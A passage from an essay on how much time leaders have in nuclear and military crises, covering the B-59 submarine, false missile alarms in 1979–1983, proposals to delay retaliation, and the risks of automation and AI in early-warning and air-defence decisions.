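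Arkhipov's account left out the torpedo, but Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, described it in a 2012 interview. According to Ketov, Savitsky thought war had begun, called for a dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky could not get down the narrow stairway because a signals officer and his equipment were in the way. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

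Parts of this account are uncertain. Ketov and three B-59 officers all said that Savitsky gave the order, but none of them witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he was angry about the press coverage and had reason to protect the navy's reputation. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 doesn't mention the incident. Accounts of the shooting also differ. Arkhipov spoke of more than 300 cannon shells, whereas the historian Serhii Plokhy, as summarised by Ross, concludes that the aircraft was dropping flares to light up the submarine for photographs. The National Interest's *Exposed* points out that the warhead needed some preparation, so Savitsky may not have been minutes from firing.

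Low batteries forced the submarine to surface, and the most dangerous moment came after it had surfaced. This evidence counts against a popular story in which Arkhipov wins an argument underwater and persuades Savitsky to surface.

The pause on the stairway was unplanned. It helped because Arkhipov used it to look again at the lights, and because the Americans really were signalling. Kennedy's delays had not helped the two men. The blockade that gave Washington more time had also brought American destroyers and aircraft into contact with exhausted crews carrying a nuclear weapon.

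### Slow messages and the hotline

Kennedy and Khrushchev could put off fighting more easily than they could communicate. A diplomatic message had to be coded, sent over commercial lines, decoded, translated and delivered, according to a 1963 *New York Times* report quoted by Dead Presidents Daily (2007). Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word letter in which Khrushchev proposed a settlement (Electrospaces, 2012). A second, tougher message arrived before the White House had finished its reply. Robert Kennedy was asking for an answer within a day, and receiving and decoding two letters of that length could have taken the whole day. Khrushchev eventually announced the withdrawal of the missiles on Radio Moscow.

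Slow communication was mostly a danger, but the confusion over the two letters let Kennedy treat the milder one, of 26 October, as the basis for a settlement. On an open line, he might have asked which letter Khrushchev meant, and Khrushchev might have felt obliged to insist on the tougher one.

Proposals for a direct link predated the crisis. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, dates an unsuccessful one to 1958. A presidential task force recommended a link in 1961 but could not persuade the military or the State Department, according to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*. Those objections ended after October 1962. On 12 December the United States submitted a working paper to an international disarmament committee, warning how easily governments misread each other in a crisis. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August.

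The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teletype for written messages, never a red telephone. Written messages let translators work from the exact words and give leaders time to think before answering. Miller stresses that governments can use such a link for any purpose, including threats. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to warn that the two powers might clash. The hotline connected only the two capitals, so it would not have helped Savitsky on the conning tower.

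### An automated blockade

In a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*, Horowitz imagined that Kennedy had an automated system that would fire on ships crossing the blockade line. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the research concerned autonomous weapons' greater speed and the loss of human control over battlefield choices. The loss of control matters more here because it could make Kennedy's threat more believable.

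The reasoning comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear bargaining. Suppose a Soviet freighter keeps sailing towards the blockade line. If Kennedy fires, he risks a nuclear war, and if he doesn't, the blockade collapses. Khrushchev may guess that Kennedy will lose his nerve, and so tell the captain to carry on. Schelling compared this kind of standoff to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An automated blockade would similarly take the decision to fire out of Kennedy's hands. His reluctance would no longer matter, and only Khrushchev could prevent an attack, by ordering the freighter to stop.

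For this to work, Khrushchev must know about the system and believe in it. Software is harder to show him than a steering wheel flying out of a car. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that a state would be very unlikely to share its source code, in case an enemy found a weakness, and that the state could gain by bluffing. An override creates another difficulty, because Khrushchev could hope that Kennedy would use it, but without one Kennedy could not correct a mistake.

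An automated blockade that fired on every ship would have mistakenly attacked the *Bucharest*, a tanker that crossed the line legitimately. Programmers could exempt tankers, but then a freighter carrying missiles might claim to be one. Somebody would have to judge whether the claim was true, and Khrushchev could again hope for leniency.

The B-59 incident would have been more dangerous if the automated system had also covered submarines. The lights and explosions around the conning tower might then have been a real attack. Savitsky would have been right that the submarine was under attack, and a second look by Arkhipov would have confirmed it. An automatic reply to the loss of the U-2 would have left no time to ask who had ordered the shot. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the same problem with the Soviet Perimeter system, which would have left little chance to override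 or de-escalate once something had triggered it. Kennedy's imaginary blockade extends the problem to conventional weapons. Horowitz has warned that such weapons may pose a large risk to stability in a crisis, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*.

Still, automation might have had benefits. Most of the ships turned back anyway, so the system would never have fired on them. If Khrushchev had believed the threat on the first day, he might have settled sooner, leaving less time for an accident at sea.

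### Do automated threats work?

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026; first reported in a 2025 preprint) tested Schelling's logic in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In both versions, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Putin keeps the final decision in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the orders are real and, in the second version, that the system is on.

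The first experiment, in September 2023, randomly assigned each of 800 members of the public to read one version. Those who read about the automated threat rated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened 12.3 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. They were also more willing to back down. About 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version.

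In February 2024 the researchers repeated the test on about 1,060 people, this time without stating explicitly whether Putin or a computer would have the final say. Participants again found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament. Because the sample was small, each politician read both versions, in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. But they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, and did not think an accident was significantly more likely with the automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, or may have found backing down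 from it easier to justify to voters.

These effects are modest, and opinions in a survey may not predict what a cabinet would do. The intelligence agencies in the story also remove the doubt a real government would have about whether the threat was a bluff. The wording further complicates the comparison, because Putin's threat concerns the use of strike aircraft against Russian forces, while the automated system reacts to their deployment. Respondents may have thought nuclear use more likely partly because the automated system had a lower threshold for acting.

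That looser trigger is also realistic, because a sensor can detect a takeoff more easily than a pilot's intentions. An automated threat may therefore have to cover harmless behaviour to cover an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz advise against building such systems despite their possible bargaining value.

### Did waiting prevent a war?

Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that bombing the bases would kill Soviet specialists, that Moscow would answer somewhere in Europe, and that millions would die. He was bargaining, so he had reason to exaggerate the danger. But American leaders did worry a great deal about Berlin, as Costlow (2025) argues in *Deterring Opportunistic Aggression During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Better evidence of the danger emerged decades later, when historians learned that Soviet forces in Cuba already had battlefield nuclear weapons. American planners did not know this, and an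 invasion following the air strike would have faced those weapons.

A faster decision would therefore probably have made war more likely, but not certain. For war to follow, the strike would have had to kill Soviet troops, Khrushchev to retaliate, Kennedy to respond, and both leaders to fail to find a way to stop. Khrushchev backed down in public on 28 October, and he might also have done so after a raid.

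We may also be giving delay too much credit because the crisis ended well. If the stairway had been clear and B-59 had fired, historians might have blamed Kennedy for the same decisions, saying that he dithered for six days and then sent destroyers after submarines he did not understand.

One way to avoid this problem is to judge each delay by what people learned or did during it, not by how the crisis ended. By this test, the early deliberation was useful because it exposed the weakness of the proposed air strike. The interval before the blockade took effect gave Khrushchev time to recall his ships, and the restraint over the U-2 left time for the talk with Dobrynin. These benefits would count in favour of waiting even if war had followed.

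Waiting was also dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that each day of the blockade carried a 2 per cent chance of an incident that neither leader could contain. Over five days, the chance of at least one such incident would be almost 10 per cent. The blockade would then have been worth the risk only if it lowered the chance of war from other causes by more than that. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Kennedy could not have estimated them, because he did not know what was happening on B-59.

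Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, came to doubt that anyone could manage such a crisis. "We lucked out, absolutely lucked out, on both sides," he said (quoted in Hatfield, *Luck in War*). Historians have also grown more doubtful. Early accounts, many by Kennedy's friends and staff, celebrated brilliant crisis management, but Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes a dangerous draw that owed much to miscalculation, late compromise and good luck.

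In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that believing nuclear weapons are controllable is itself dangerous. He writes in *Remembering the Cuban missile crisis, with humility* that leaders in 1962 were overconfident about what they knew and whether it was enough, and that commemorating the crisis as a success can revive the same overconfidence. If the outcome depended on things the leaders neither knew about nor controlled, then avoiding war is weak evidence that their methods worked.

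This is a strong objection to treating October 1962 as proof that pauses prevent wars. It is less damaging to the case for pauses, because the blocked stairway, though lucky, would not have helped if Arkhipov had lacked a moment to look at the lights or the authority to call his captain back. Radchenko (2025), in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the United States and Russia now have much better procedures for preventing a catastrophe. But they can write procedures only for dangers they know about, and B-59's commanders kept the danger on their submarine secret for decades.

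## False nuclear alarms and the proposal to wait before retaliating

Armed forces have long known that their warning systems raise false alarms, and they have written procedures for handling them. But they have much less time to follow those procedures than Kennedy had to deliberate in October 1962. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes much less. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are especially useful for studying this problem because officials noted the times in memos that are now declassified.

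### From detection to impact

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the American system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites would report a launch first, and ground radars would pick up the missiles some minutes later. The two relied on different physical effects, so whatever fooled one was unlikely to fool the other. The data went to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Warnings also went to the Pentagon's command centre, its backup site in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

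When something looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts held a conference call. In 1979 they held 78 calls to evaluate possible threats to North America, in addition to more than 1,500 routine ones. A more serious warning led to a threat assessment conference with senior officers. Only the last level, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president, and by October 1980 nobody had called one.

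The table shows roughly how an attack with land-based missiles would unfold. It combines the senators' description with figures for more recent practice from *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after launch | Satellites detect the rocket motors. |
| Within 2 minutes of the warning | Operators judge whether it is real and report it. |
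| Several minutes after launch | Radars start to track the missiles. |
| Minute 25 | Last chance to order a launch before impact, because the launch sequence takes at least 5 minutes. |
| Minute 30 | The warheads land. |

The deadline at minute 25 exists because of launch under attack, the posture of firing nuclear weapons after warning of an incoming strike but before it lands. According to Falcone and colleagues, the United States adopted it in 1979, fearing that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy its land-based missiles in their silos.

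The president gets only part of the 25 minutes. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, points out in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019) that staff must first reach the president, confirm the president's identity, explain what the enemy seems to be doing and present the options with their likely consequences. He adds that any president will probably lack a deep understanding of the system. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

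A missile fired from a submarine could leave even less time. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from the sea off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, got the call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that he told Brzezinski it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", which is about as long as the launch sequence alone takes.

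### Test data on a live screen, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's live warning display showed a simulated Soviet attack of more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. Staff could not tell at first that the missiles were imaginary. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Jimmy Carter in a memo that a test scenario had got into the operational computer. Odom forwarded the memo within the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

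Some of the satellites and radars also sent their data straight to the other command posts, where officers could see that these sensors were working normally and detecting nothing. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that this data conflicted with the warning. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference ruled the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. According to *November 9, 1979*, a short US Air Force history, NORAD was confident after eight minutes that there was no attack.

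Meanwhile ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), missile crews also went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. But Brown wrote in his memo, within two weeks of the alarm, that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force.

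The most famous part of the story may have happened on a different night. In a memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other sensors showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to 9 November, but the hour and the numbers fit 3 June 1980 at least as well. An alarm that night began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and screens showed first 200 missiles and then 2,020.

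The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter on 14 November that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply, sent on 4 December, called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Brezhnev had reason to worry, because a Soviet officer who saw the fighters and the command post take off could not have known that a computer test was the cause. When journalists later asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

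Brown found the episode reassuring overall, because people had overridden the computer. Marshall Shulman, who advised the State Department on Soviet policy, wrote that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. His concern had merit, since NORAD had already asked for a separate computer to run its tests on but had not received the money.

### Stray twos, June 1980

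Seven months later, NORAD's computers raised three more false alarms in ten days. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were open. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty component began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memo to Carter, describes two false alarms. On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. On 3 June it showed 2 missiles and then 200, and in less than two minutes the command sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display that day, the Pentagon's screen also began to show an attack, and it later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. The threat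 assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the alarm began.

That is slightly longer than a Russian missile would take to arrive, but Hart and Goldwater report that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's screen, which received its data by another route, had shown nothing. The duty officer at the Pentagon called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD had confirmed this, because the procedure for such a conference was already under way.

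NORAD then changed its software to catch the error if it happened again. On 6 June it ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The twos came back, the new software failed to catch them, and bomber crews started their engines again. The alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), and the bomber alert ended after 17 minutes. Engineers eventually blamed a 46-cent chip, though Brown reported that they had been unable to make it fail again.

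Opinions differ on how dangerous the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting nuclear war. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses their findings to defend land-based missiles against the charge that false alarms make them dangerous. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings nearly caused an international crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose research the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

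Sagan's point is hard to dismiss, because the checks worked on days when nobody had much reason to expect an attack. But the senators also worried about the opposite error, and asked whether crews busy tracing stray data would have recognised a real attack that followed.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that received their data. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recalls that relations with Washington were tense and that the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

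Petrov doubted the alarm because his training had taught him that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and the computers were reporting five. He also distrusted the satellites. He was a software engineer who had worked on the system, and the Soviet Union had put it into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, but they would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later, and Petrov had to report before they could settle the question. He later said he had taken about five minutes, but there is no public Soviet record as detailed as Brown's memos to check this against.

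A wrong report from Petrov would probably not have started a nuclear war, because Soviet leaders were probably not ready to launch on a satellite warning alone. Popular accounts often say that he prevented such a war, while Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, writes more cautiously that he "may have saved the world". Soviet forces planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate with what survived. They were also preparing to be able to launch while under attack, but even then they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. At most, a warning could have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command, which made the missiles ready to fire.

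Petrov was also several levels below anyone who could order a launch. The computer sent a serious alarm up the chain automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it. One semi-official Russian account places the incident in July. His judgment is still impressive, because he did not know how his superiors would react and he was contradicting a system whose designers took pride in having computers make the assessment instead of people.

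His reasoning could also have been wrong. An enemy who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before it could respond might have started with only a few missiles. The lack of any missiles on radar was better evidence of a false alarm than the small number reported, but someone had to wait for the radar evidence.

### Fifteen minutes in virtual reality

No president has ever had to make this decision, so Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built a simulation of it. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card of codes a president would use to authorise a launch. A participant wearing a virtual-reality headset plays the president. Early-warning systems report nuclear missiles on their way to the United States, and the participant has 15 minutes to respond. The available retaliatory strikes would kill between 5 and 45 million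 people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a summary from Kütt's institute.

Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations to learn which options people considered valid and what information and advice influenced them. They collected data between September and December 2021. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton SGS's project page, *The Nuclear Biscuit*.

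Kütt said the great majority chose one of the three strike options. Most picked one that would escalate the war, and very few decided not to respond, according to ISPR's *15 minutes to save the world*, which reprints a *Guardian* report. Weiner said people felt they were deciding under uncertainty. Princeton SGS reports that the researchers concluded a president facing an incoming strike might not meet the basic expectations of rational decision-making.

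Students and policy professionals may behave differently from a president, and the participants all knew that nobody would die. The results also don't show how many of them would have held back if they'd had an hour to decide.

Some of them may have chosen a strike because the advisers offered only strikes. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that in a separate survey, more people chose not to launch when Weiner told them explicitly that they could. Most of those who changed their answer would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner argues that advisers should always present not launching as an option, as prominently as the others.

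The psychologist Paul Slovic, the naval officer Daniel Post and colleagues found a related effect in a survey about a war with Iran. Some respondents chose between no nuclear strike and one that would kill 100,000 civilians. When the researchers added a third option that would kill two million, more people chose the smaller strike. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) warns that even people appalled by a strike that kills thousands may come to support it as a lesser evil. A president with ten more minutes would still have the same options, so the extra time may help little unless someone uses it to question them.

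### What a few more minutes are worth

A simple model shows why small amounts of time can matter a great deal. Suppose that false alarms arrive at random, at a rate of r per year, and take an average of m minutes to resolve. Suppose also that the time to resolve them follows an exponential distribution. This means that people clear most alarms quickly but a few drag on, and that an open alarm is always equally likely to be resolved in the next minute, however long it has lasted. The number of alarms per year that are still unresolved after T minutes is then:

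r × exp(−T/m)

Suppose there are ten alarms a year, and they take an average of three minutes to resolve. If the president has six minutes, 10 × exp(−2), or 1.35 alarms a year, will still be unresolved at the deadline, which is about one every nine months. With 12 minutes, the number falls to 0.18 a year, or about one every five and a half years. Doubling the time therefore reduces the number of unresolved alarms by 86 per cent.

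These numbers are illustrative. A rate of ten is well below the 78 calls about possible threats in 1979 but well above the number that reached senior officers. An unresolved alarm also would not start a war by itself, because the president would still have to order a launch based on it.

Researchers have published fuller models. In *Accidental Nuclear War: A Risk Assessment* (1986), Wallace, Crissey and Sennott asked how likely a false alarm was to outlast the time available for a decision, particularly in a crisis when both sides were on high alert. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler combined randomly arriving alarms with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. They also estimated how often crises occur and how likely leaders are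 to launch in response to a false alarm. This makes their model more useful for comparing ways to reduce the risk, but its results depend on how readily leaders would launch, which nobody has observed.

All such models become less reliable in a crisis, when forces move, rivals test missiles and officers are slower to dismiss a warning. If alarms arrive twice as often and take twice as long to resolve (r = 20, m = 6), the chance that at least one lasts longer than 6 minutes during a two-week crisis is about one in four, compared with one in twenty during two calm weeks. A 12-minute window would reduce the chance in a crisis to one in ten.

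The model also assumes that alarms are independent of each other, but the alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 came from the same fault. In a tense week, a second warning could easily have looked like confirmation of the first. Brown had the opposite concern, that repeated false alarms might lead crews to ignore a real one.

Some alarms take much longer to resolve than others, which the average does not show. A threat assessment conference in June 1978 lasted seven minutes (Odom, 1978, *Daily Report Item*). Another, in March 1980, took five minutes to establish that Soviet training missiles were going to land in Kamchatka (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). The one on 3 June 1980 ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

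Suppose that nine of the ten alarms each year take 1 minute on average, and the tenth takes 21. The overall average is still 3 minutes, but now 0.77 alarms a year last longer than 6 minutes, and 0.56 last longer than 12. The extra 6 minutes remove only about a quarter of the dangerous alarms, because nearly all the alarms that last past 6 minutes are slow ones. A president would need hours to deal with those.

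Checks on an alarm also become available only at particular times. If a radar can first detect a missile ten minutes after launch, delaying the decision from minute six to minute nine adds no radar evidence, while delaying it to minute eleven might settle whether the alarm is real.

### Deciding after the attack

Winnefeld proposes an option called "decide under attack", in which a president who was unsure about a warning could order a retaliatory strike that would begin a few hours later. If the warning turned out to be false, the president would cancel the order. If it was real and the president had been killed, the strike would go ahead. Submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles would carry it out.

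Winnefeld would keep immediate launch as an option for a president who was certain. Falcone and colleagues go further and would make delay the normal posture, because they think that just having the option of immediate launch puts pressure on a president to use it. They would wait for better evidence, such as agreement from more sensors or the impact of a weapon, before responding.

In the model, waiting before retaliating would extend the window from minutes to hours. Even the slow alarms in the last example would almost all be over after two hours, with only 0.003 a year, or about one every 300 years, still open. A false alarm about incoming missiles could hardly last that long anyway, because the missiles would fail to arrive.

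Critics object that the United States would lose its silo-based missiles if it waited. It would certainly lose some, but Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds would probably survive. They add that the surviving missiles would have fewer military targets, because many Russian silos would be empty after the attack. The better reply is that submarines at sea would survive in any case, so the president could retaliate without the silo missiles.

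If so, the need for silo missiles is open to question. Andreasen notes in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time* that the former defence secretary William Perry thought the United States should retire them. Andreasen wants countries to take their missiles off prompt launch, starting with those in silos. Winnefeld would keep the silo missiles as insurance against a technical failure in the submarines or bombers, and for the rare case in which the president was sure.

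A harder objection concerns decapitation, an attack that kills the president or destroys the means of sending orders. A president who waits for the first explosion may die in it. Winnefeld's answer is the delayed order, under which the strike goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. Another answer is to delegate authority in advance. An adviser in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation recommends passing launch authority to the vice-president in case the president is killed. The Soviet Union's answer was Perimeter, the semi-automated system described earlier. Each arrangement makes retaliation after a real attack more likely, but also creates another way to retaliate by mistake.

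With the delayed order, the mistake would be failing to cancel it. Winnefeld considers this extremely unlikely because it would require a false warning, a presidential order and the loss of either the president or the whole command system within the same few hours. This argument is good if these events are independent, but they might have a common cause. Falcone and colleagues describe how an enemy could insert false signals into several warning systems, wait for the launch order and then cut communications. They argue that the delay would still leave time to find another way to send the cancellation, since no bombs would have fallen.

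An order that lapsed unless somebody renewed it would avoid this danger but would bring back the problem of decapitation. A government could reduce both risks by authorizing a short list of successors to confirm the order after an attack. The successors would need secure communications and a way to find out what had happened, and more people would hold the power to start a nuclear war.

The last objection is that waiting weakens deterrence. An attacker might hope to destroy the silos without provoking a full response, or to leave the survivors too confused to respond. Winnefeld argues that the present arrangement already encourages attackers to hope for confusion, because an uncertain president might do nothing. If enemies knew that a delayed strike would follow, confusing the president would gain them little. The policy works this way only if enemies know about it and believe it, which is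 easier to achieve for a country that can keep missile submarines hidden at sea.

A country that lacks confidence in its second strike has a much stronger reason to launch early. Andreasen quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in 2021 that China was developing the ability to launch on warning and under attack. Russia might also worry that taking only land-based missiles off prompt launch would leave the United States with an advantage, so Andreasen suggests that both countries agree to keep their missile submarines farther from their targets. The missiles would then take longer to arrive, which would give each leader more time to decide without requiring either country to have more confidence in its second strike.

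### When AI adds time and when it adds confidence

AI could help officers assess alarms like those of June 1980. The officers that month relied on illogical numbers, screens that disagreed and sensors that detected no missiles. Software could compare these clues in a second and display any conflict in plain words, which would leave more time for the decision.

Suppose better software gives the president 8 minutes instead of 6. In the first version of the model, the number of unresolved alarms falls from 1.35 a year to 0.69. But if the software also makes errors harder to investigate, so that the average time to resolve an alarm rises from 3 minutes to 4, the number goes back up to 10 × exp(−8/4), or 1.35 a year.

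Falcone and colleagues describe how this might happen in a fictional scene set in 2028. A technical sergeant is used to checking each warning against the raw sensor data, but a new machine learning system makes that data inaccessible. When the screen shows an incoming missile, the sergeant has less than two minutes to report and nothing to compare the warning with. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) makes the similar but more general point that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions.

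Merging data can also remove useful disagreement. As a temporary repair in June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer that sent the same information to every command post. This eliminated the stray twos, but if the backup had failed, every post might have seen the same false attack.

A good record can also mislead operators. Real attacks are so rare that software which reports "no attack" will be right day after day, and Falcone and colleagues warn that this teaches people to trust it too much, a case of automation bias. The rarity of attacks also means that most warnings can be false even when the software is highly accurate. If one suspicious event in 100,000 is a real attack, and the software catches every attack but wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack. The software is 99.9 per cent accurate, but a warning from it has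 only about a 1 per cent chance of being true.

A second system could raise that figure a lot, but only if it used different sensors and made different mistakes. Two systems trained on similar simulated attacks could easily share blind spots. Falcone and colleagues give the example of software fitted so closely to Russian and Chinese missiles that it misclassifies a new North Korean one.

Developers could measure the difference before putting such software into service. They could replay the 1980 false alarm, in which stray twos appeared in the missile counts, to several crews, some with the new software and some with only the sensor displays, and time how long each took to find the fault. They should run the replay on a separate computer, because the false alarm of November 1979 happened when test data got into the live warning system.

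## Air-defence errors and the limits of human review

Officers caught the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they had several minutes to check other screens. Air-defence crews usually have less time, and they sometimes shoot down the wrong aircraft. The three cases below, from 1988, 2003 and 2020, are useful because in each a person decided to fire, and official investigators later worked out what that person knew and what nobody checked.

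### USS Vincennes: a correct screen and a wrong report

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. The attack killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and shows the tracks to the crew. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the decision to fire came 7 minutes and 5 seconds after the ship first detected the airliner. Captain Will Rogers, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, knew about a possible threat for roughly the last 3 minutes and 40 seconds and had less than a minute for the final decision.

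The first mistake was identifying the airliner as a fighter. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code, and some codes belong only to military aircraft. An operator on Vincennes picked up a code that the navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14, but the airliner had sent only a civilian code. The investigators concluded that the operator had left the query aimed at the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

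The second mistake concerned altitude. The radar showed the airliner climbing steadily, and it had reached almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile. But one crew member kept announcing that it was descending and speeding up, as an attacking fighter might. The captain's main air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the screen in front of him, which would have shown the climb. The senior officers' large shared displays could not show altitude. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people who are sure of an attack unconsciously make the data fit that belief.

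The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers, so his decision to fire did not result from automation bias.

Rogers's adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away. Rogers held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar, then fired when the aircraft was about 10 miles away. At the airliner's speed, this gained about a minute and a half. The altitude reports had been correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, so the false reports of a descent arrived during the delay.

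Other people had better information. An officer in the same room saw the aircraft climbing, jumped up and told Rogers that it might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. About 18 miles away, the captain of the frigate Sides had judged the aircraft harmless, and members of the crew thought it was an airliner. Sides was already under Rogers's tactical command, so he could have asked its crew what they saw.

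Vincennes's plan to fire also went through a formal review. The ship's crew told the task force's headquarters that they intended to fire unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first. His headquarters had no usable live data link, so he had to rely on the ship's own identification of the aircraft. The warnings didn't say clearly which aircraft they were for, and the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the frequency they were sent on.

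Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the error probably had not settled the decision to fire, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crist's view seems more persuasive, since the investigators called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

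### Patriot: a minute to doubt the machine

In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The soldiers queried its transponder, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen. They had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from the wrong classification to the Tornado's destruction at three minutes.

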